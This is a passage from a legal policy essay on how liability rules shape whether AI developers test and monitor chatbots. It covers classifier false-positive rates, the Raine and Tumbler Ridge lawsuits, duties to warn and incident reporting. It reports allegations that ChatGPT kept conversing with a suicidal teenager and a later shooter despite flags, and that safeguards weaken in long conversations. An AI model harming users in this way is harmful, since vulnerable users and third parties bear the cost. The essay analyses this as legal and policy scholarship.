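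Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that this is mere transparency, because developers have to publish only the assessments they conduct. Polinsky and Shavell's model supports the objection, since it shows that companies can end up testing less when they must publish results but don't have to test. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by making developers explain publicly how they assess risks. A company that assessed almost nothing would have to publish an embarrassing framework, but each company still has much freedom to decide how thoroughly to assess risks.

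New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. An amendment in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law, with the same $500 million revenue threshold for the largest developers (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Developers must publish a report before they deploy a new or substantially modified model, but the law generally doesn't prescribe technical safeguards. Its main tool is transparency, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. The legislature declares that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*), but this is a statement of purpose, and Marsh could not sue on it.

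The size of the penalty also affects whether developers test. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and California's is $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. If a law with a $1 million fine required the test in the example, a developer under the knowledge rule would save $1 million by skipping it and risk a fine of the same size, so any chance of escaping the fine would make skipping the test cheaper on average. Large developers have other reasons to obey the law, but the fine adds little to those reasons.

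In *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (2010), Albert Lin argues that courts should treat a failure to test chemicals as a public nuisance, without requiring proof that anyone was injured. For chatbots, this would let a case begin before anyone had discovered a false answer. But a judge would have to decide which of the endless possible tests the developer should have run, without an injury as evidence of what it had missed.

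### Keeping test results out of court

Another remedy for the penalty for knowledge that Wagner describes is to bar plaintiffs from using a company's test results against it. The case for this is strongest under negligence when tests are imperfect. Suppose the $1 million test catches only three-quarters of defects. A developer that tests will still sometimes release a defective model, and the test report may then help a plaintiff argue that the developer should have done more. If g is the probability that a court finds the developer negligent in that situation, the expected cost to a developer that tests is $1.8 million + $2.5 million × g.

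Suppose courts detect a missing test only 20 percent of the time, so a developer expects to pay $2.8 million if it doesn't test. If the test report raises g to 80 percent, the developer expects to pay $3.8 million if it does test. It will therefore skip the test, even though testing would prevent $7.5 million of harm on average. If the law kept the report out of court and g fell to 20 percent, the developer would expect to pay $2.3 million if it tested, so it would test.

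In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that keeps out of court the information that local governments collect to identify dangerous roads for a federal safety program. Congress had feared that local governments would avoid looking for hazards if crash victims could use the information against them. The law doesn't protect accident reports that the police collected for their own purposes. A similar rule for AI could keep a developer's evaluations out of court while still letting plaintiffs use customer complaints and their own tests of the model.

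However, protecting test reports from use as evidence can reduce repairs. Suppose the developer finds the defect and knows that a $500,000 filter will satisfy the law after a complaint. If victims have only a 5 percent chance of proving negligence without the report, leaving the defect in place costs the developer $3 million on average, which is less than the $4 million repair. If victims could use the report as evidence, their chance would be much higher and the developer would make the repair.

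Protecting test results from use by plaintiffs has a worse effect under the knowledge rule. A developer that tests for commercial reasons might stop if a bad result forced it to repair the model early, and protection would remove that worry. But if nobody could prove that the developer knew about a problem, it could keep the result to itself and wait for complaints, so there would be more testing but no less harm. A better rule would protect the results only if the developer repaired the problems it found within a set time. Developers that made repairs would still benefit, because plaintiffs harmed by an earlier version, or by errors the repair missed, could not use the results against them.

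The California Legislature's *SB 53* doesn't go this far. Developers must summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and the law treats these summaries as confidential. It also exempts certain reports from requests under the state's public records law. This stops a journalist or competitor from getting them from the state, but it doesn't by itself prevent a court from ordering the developer to produce its own copy.

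### Permission to test for illegal images

For some kinds of output, the law has prevented direct testing. In the UK, making or possessing an image of child sexual abuse is a crime even if a computer generated it. A developer that tests whether its image generator can produce such images therefore commits a crime if the generator produces one. In the example's terms, this makes t very large. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, reports that most companies have had to use indirect and imperfect methods.

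Parliament addressed this in section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets the government make regulations that give authorized testers a defense. The section covers child abuse images, extreme pornography and nonconsensual intimate images, so a developer could get permission to test whether its generator will make a fake intimate picture of Marsh. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains that without such tests, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked. The government can charge for an authorization, attach conditions to it and withdraw it, and the regulations can make breaking the conditions a crime. The AI Security Institute expects the government to authorize only a few organizations.

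Permission makes the test easier to run but doesn't give a developer a reason to run it. Under a pure knowledge rule, the developer in the example wouldn't run even a legal test. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, made a similar point when the government announced the plan, welcoming it but calling for testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Permission alone may be enough for large companies in this case, because few scandals would damage them more than a product that makes child abuse images. It is less likely to be enough for a small, little-known company.

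Section 111 doesn't require a developer to repair what a test reveals. The same Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess or supply a model optimized to make child abuse images. According to the UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), this offense targets people who adapt models for that purpose and will not criminalize AI developers. A company that found a weakness in a general-purpose generator and released it anyway would therefore probably not commit this offense. The government could require repairs by authorizing tests on condition that the developer fix any serious weakness before release.

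Authorizing outsiders to test models may do more than authorizing developers to. According to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers would be able to authorize charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and reports child abuse images online, to test models. If the foundation tests a model and sends the developer the results, the developer gets the knowledge without paying for it and can't avoid it. Even a knowledge rule can then influence whether the developer fixes the model. But the foundation can test a model before release only if the developer gives it access, and a developer that would rather not know can refuse.

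## What each rule does to monitoring after release

After release, a developer that runs the service can find the model's errors by reading the logs. It might find the false sentence about Marsh in March, the week after the clinic read it, instead of in June, when she complains.

Under a knowledge rule, however, finding the sentence exposes the company to liability if it then does nothing. In the earlier example, a model defamed 1,000 doctors and only 50 complained. If a monitoring program found 600 of the accusations, the company would have to correct at least 600 and could be sued over any it corrected too slowly. Without the program, it would correct 50 and owe nothing for the rest. The company would pay for the program and the extra corrections, while most of the benefit would go to the doctors.

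If the law treats output as the developer's own speech and imposes liability without fault, the developer owes damages for an accusation whether or not it has found the accusation. Finding it early then saves money if enough victims sue. Under negligence, failing to monitor can be careless, but plaintiffs can also use the logs to prove their case. An immunity with *Cox*'s narrow definition of intent would let a developer read its logs and ignore what it found at little risk. With tort law's broader definition, a confirmed finding would matter almost as much as it does under the knowledge rule.

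### Ways to know less

A developer can avoid knowledge without doing anything that looks suspicious. It can delete conversations after a few days, or let software block bad answers without showing them to a person. It can score each message but never add up the scores for one account. It can also release a model's weights without running a service, which leaves it with no conversations to read and no way to recall the copies.

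Each of these choices can also have an innocent reason. For instance, short retention periods protect users' privacy, and a hospital may insist on them. A court therefore can't infer willful blindness from any of these choices alone.

*In re Aimster* (2003) suggests that a court might want more than encryption before it finds willful blindness. Aimster, a file-sharing service, encrypted its users' exchanges and then argued that it couldn't know what they were copying. The Seventh Circuit treated this as willful blindness, but it had other evidence, including a tutorial that used copyrighted music as its examples of what to share. A company that encrypts its medical chatbot's conversations would be in a much better position. But a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve the relevant records, and courts can punish it for deleting them.

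### Anderson's argument after *Cox*

Copyright law may reward a developer for having no contact with its users. A fall 2025 note by Ben Anderson in an NYU law journal starts from the *Sony* rule, which protects sellers of products with substantial lawful uses. Most generative models would qualify. But Sony had no further contact with customers after selling them a Betamax, whereas a company that runs a chatbot deals with its users every day. In April 2025, the judge in the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft mentioned such a continuing relationship when he let a contributory infringement claim proceed.

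A continuing relationship with users also matters for vicarious liability, which requires the ability to supervise infringers and a financial benefit from infringement, but not knowledge of it. Courts treat the power to block a user as evidence of the ability to supervise, and OpenAI's terms of use reserve that power. Napster, which ran a central index of files, was vicariously liable, while some developers of decentralized file-sharing software were not, because they couldn't supervise anyone. Anderson concludes that developers of open models will generally fare better than those that keep control of their services, and worries that the law may "reward a lack of oversight".

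*Cox* undermines much of the first half of this argument. Cox had a continuing relationship with every subscriber and could disconnect any of them, but still won. A developer therefore doesn't become liable for contributing to its users' infringement merely by monitoring them.

The half about vicarious liability still holds, since *Cox* did not change that doctrine, but the need to prove a financial benefit limits it. As Anderson notes, the copyright owner must show that infringement attracted or kept customers. The Fourth Circuit had already overturned the vicarious liability verdict against Cox in 2024 because subscribers paid the same fee whether or not they infringed. A chatbot company that charges a flat subscription could make the same defense, although some people may subscribe because they want pictures of a studio's characters. Anderson thinks free accounts may also provide a financial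 benefit, because they lead people to paid ones.

The rest of the argument concerns the power to supervise, which a chatbot company has whether or not it reads its logs. The doctrine encourages such a company to monitor, because the company can avoid liability by fully using that power. The doctrine does create a bad incentive earlier, when a developer chooses between running a service and releasing weights, but few companies would give up a profitable service for this reason alone.

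Anderson would instead ask whether the developer could reasonably have used a better design or process, including filters, adversarial testing and cutting off repeat infringers. Developers that met this standard would get some protection from vicarious liability. Monitoring would then count in a company's favor, but after *Cox*, Congress would have to make this standard a general test of contributory infringement, because lower courts can't.

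### A million flags

Monitoring usually starts with a classifier, a program that scores conversations and flags those that look dangerous. Suppose a service handles a billion conversations, of which one in a million, or 1,000, contains a serious threat of violence. The classifier catches 90 percent of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everything else. It produces 900 true flags and about 1,000,000 false ones, so the chance that a flagged conversation contains a threat is

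900 / 1,000,900 ≈ 0.09%

or about one in 1,100. The classifier is accurate by ordinary standards, but real threats are so rare that false alarms swamp them.

A flag this weak shouldn't count as knowledge of a threat. It doesn't make the danger obvious, as red-flag knowledge requires, and the chance that a flagged conversation is a real threat is far below the high probability that willful blindness requires. The CJEU and Judge Seeborg were willing to attribute knowledge to companies whose software had done the reviewing, but those companies had used the review to approve a business partner or an advertisement. Here the flags are an unsorted list of mostly innocent conversations. The company does know that the list contains about 900 real threats. Under *Viacom*, that general knowledge would not require the company to do anything, but under negligence it is a good reason to sort the list.

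Human reviewers spending three minutes on each flag would need about 50,000 hours, a year's work for 28 people. If the service handled its billion conversations in a week, it would need about 1,250 reviewers. If they recognized nine in ten of the real threats and wrongly confirmed one in a hundred of the false alarms, they would pass on 810 real threats and 10,000 false ones.

After this review, a person at the company has read each conversation, so Feng's objection that only people can know things no longer applies. The company knows what the user wrote but still doesn't know whether the user means it, because more than nine in ten of the confirmed flags are wrong. How much these errors matter depends on what the law requires the company to do next. Reporting 10,000 harmless people to the police would be far worse than the nuisance of ending their conversations.

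Several flags on one account can be much better evidence than one. Suppose one user in a million were planning violence, and the classifier had the same error rates for each of a user's conversations. The chance that a user with one flag was planning violence would again be about 0.09 percent. If the errors were independent, a second flag would raise it to 45 percent and a third to more than 99 percent. In practice they aren't independent, because a novelist writing about a shooting will set off the classifier repeatedly. But a company that never counts flags by account still gives up some of its best evidence.

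### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Repeated flags are central to the lawsuit that Matthew and Maria Raine filed in August 2025. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's law firm, Edelson PC, filed in San Francisco, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image as Adam sent it and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April.

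The Raines also allege that OpenAI could have analyzed patterns across whole conversations, and that its systems never stopped a conversation, although they refused requests for copyrighted text. They say the last photograph Adam sent, which they describe as a clear warning, scored zero for self-harm. If so, a system that scored each item separately missed the most urgent one.

These are allegations, and the scores could have been produced after Adam's death, because OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers and someone with his messages could run them through it. Scores produced that way would show what OpenAI could have known. It would take records from the time to show what its systems actually registered, and testimony or review logs to show whether any employee saw it.

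OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and has argued that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. On the day the family sued, the company acknowledged in a public post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That admission was about the safeguards in general, but it helps a negligence claim because Adam's conversations were very long.

The family's claims are for defective design, inadequate warnings and negligence, so they don't depend on proof that anyone at OpenAI knew about Adam. Without a classifier, the complaint would contain fewer damaging numbers. But ignorance protects a company less when the victim's family has the conversations, as Adam's family did after finding them on his devices.

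California's courts are coordinating suits like this one. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families in San Francisco who were still waiting to learn whether courts can hold the company legally responsible. No court appears to have made findings on the Raines' allegations. In a separate federal wrongful-death case, Judge Seeborg refused to wait for parallel state proceedings. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that failure-to-warn claims depend on which specific risks the defendant knew about, and that these may differ between users who harm themselves and users who harm others.

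### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI has acknowledged that it banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, that she opened another, and that it did not tell the police about the first. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" about this.

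The plaintiffs allege that an automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Edelson PC (2026), which also represents some of these families. They allege that a safety team then read the conversations, concluded that the user posed a credible and specific threat to real people, and urged the company's leaders to notify the police, but that the leaders refused and only closed the account. British Columbia makes a similar allegation in its own suit, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

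If the allegations are true, this is the clearest example of knowledge in any of the AI cases, because employees had read what a particular user wrote and judged it dangerous. Yet a host's duty might have ended with the ban. Notice and takedown is designed for harm that comes from content on the service, where removing the content is enough. Here the danger came from a person. Banning her did not make her less dangerous, and it made her harder to monitor until she opened a new account.

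The plaintiffs must therefore establish a duty to warn. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, it refused to hold a county liable for releasing a youth who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighborhood. The students of one small school are easier to identify than the children of a neighborhood, but this difference helps the plaintiffs only if Van Rootselaar's conversations pointed to the school. They must also persuade a court that a chatbot company is enough like a therapist to owe such a duty. They also bring claims, including product liability and aiding and abetting, over what ChatGPT told her.

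The alleged recommendation to call the police is powerful evidence, and it exists only because OpenAI had a team that reviewed flags. OpenAI has a simpler defense in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company comparing the two cases might decide that reviewing flags was a mistake.

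Reviewers can also wrongly clear a user. In April 2026, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleged that OpenAI's system had flagged her former partner for "mass casualty weapons" and that a human reviewer had then restored his account. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* also reports her claim that the company called her own report of his abuse "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. If her account is accurate, OpenAI had warnings about him from both its own system and her report.

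Families in the Tumbler Ridge cases filed seven suits against OpenAI in federal court in California in April, and The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported 30 more in September. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (motions quoted in Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The court appears not to have ruled on those motions as of early December.

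On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of the chat logs released on December 8 but kept conversations about weapons and explosives sealed for now. She ruled on public access to the records, not on whether OpenAI was negligent.

### Protecting, requiring and reporting

Legislators could protect companies that check voluntarily, as Congress did after *Stratton Oakmont* and the EU did in Article 7 of the DSA. A similar rule for developers would stop a court from treating a company's use of a classifier as proof that it knew of the 100 threats the classifier missed. But Article 7 preserves the hosting exemption, which a developer may not have. It also doesn't, and shouldn't, excuse a host that finds illegal content and leaves it up. Such protection makes checking less risky, but it doesn't give a company a reason to do it.

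A duty to monitor would give developers that reason. The EU forbids general monitoring duties for hosts, partly because hosts would have to search other people's speech. A narrower duty for chatbots could focus on what the model wrote. The developer might have to sample answers that accuse a named person of a crime and check them against public records. This could find the sentence about Marsh without anyone judging what the clinic's staff had in mind. But an answer often reveals the question, so reviewers would need to see as little of the surrounding conversation as possible.

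Incident reporting lets a regulator learn what companies have found. Developers covered by California's SB 53 must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours. Both laws cover events such as a dangerous loss of control over a model, so a developer would probably not have to report a flagged user like Van Rootselaar. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to track and report serious incidents, including deaths that a model has led to, but a report made after a death comes too late to protect the victim.

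A reporting duty that begins with discovery has the same weakness as a knowledge rule, because a company that discovers nothing has nothing to report. The American law on child sexual abuse images suggests that such a duty can still work. Online services must report these images to a national clearinghouse once they have actual knowledge of them, but the law expressly does not require them to search. The clearinghouse still received about 20 million reports in 2024, mostly because large companies search voluntarily. Their searches rely heavily on matching known images, which is cheap and rarely wrong, and the law limits their liability for reporting. A developer guessing which of a million flagged users is dangerous would have neither a cheap, reliable method nor that legal protection.

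A continuing duty to warn would help Marsh most. The American Law Institute's 1997 product rules require a seller to warn customers after a sale if it knows, or reasonably should know, of a substantial risk, if it can identify and reach the people who need the warning, and if the risk justifies the cost of warning them. A chatbot company with logs can often do this better than a manufacturer. When the company learns that the accusation is false, it can search for conversations in which the model made the accusation and send those users a correction. If the clinic got the correction before choosing between applicants, Marsh might still get the job.

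Courts developed this duty mainly for physical dangers, so applying it to reputational harm would require a new law or a judge willing to extend it. The duty also wouldn't discourage companies from deleting logs quickly unless the law set a minimum retention period, because a company could otherwise delete its logs and truthfully say it no longer knew whom to warn.

### Users' privacy

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and violent thoughts they will never act on. If they expect a stranger to read those conversations, some will stop asking for help, possibly including those in most distress. In the August 2025 post that the Raines quote, OpenAI said its reviewers could alert the police to imminent threats of serious physical harm to others, but that it did not refer self-harm cases to them, out of respect for users' privacy.

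Stored conversations can also reach people neither the user nor the company expected. In January 2026, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give copyright plaintiffs a sample of 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations, nearly all presumably from people with no connection to the dispute. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI cited Canadian privacy law and the U.S. Stored Communications Act, which restricts disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley found the Canadian-law argument too vague and ruled that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, chatbot users will have less protection than people who send email.

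Privacy is therefore a real reason to keep conversations only briefly, even when doing so also suits the company. But privacy and monitoring conflict less than they seem to, because software can scan each conversation as it happens and save only what it flags. In the example, the company would keep about 0.1 percent of conversations and could delete each one once reviewers had cleared it. Correcting old falsehoods requires keeping more, since nobody in March could have known that an unflagged answer would matter in June. To do this, a company could keep encrypted logs for a limited time and search them only for accusations it had since confirmed to be false.

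### Regulators and the same records

Changing the liability rule would not remove all the legal risk of keeping records, because regulators could still demand them as evidence. The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The subpoenas don't establish that either company did anything wrong.

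The FTC can act against deceptive claims without proving that a company meant to deceive. If a developer advertises strong safeguards and its own incident reports show them failing, those reports are evidence against it, even if no victim sues and the law would not hold it liable for any particular output. States enforce similar laws. On October 14, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these suits to earlier claims against Meta.

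The same laws can also punish a company for having too few records. If a developer tells customers it monitors for abuse, then cuts its review team to avoid learning about abuse, a regulator can pursue it for making a false promise. This only helps where the company has promised something. The FTC has much less to subpoena from a developer that says nothing about monitoring, keeps no logs and reviews no flags.
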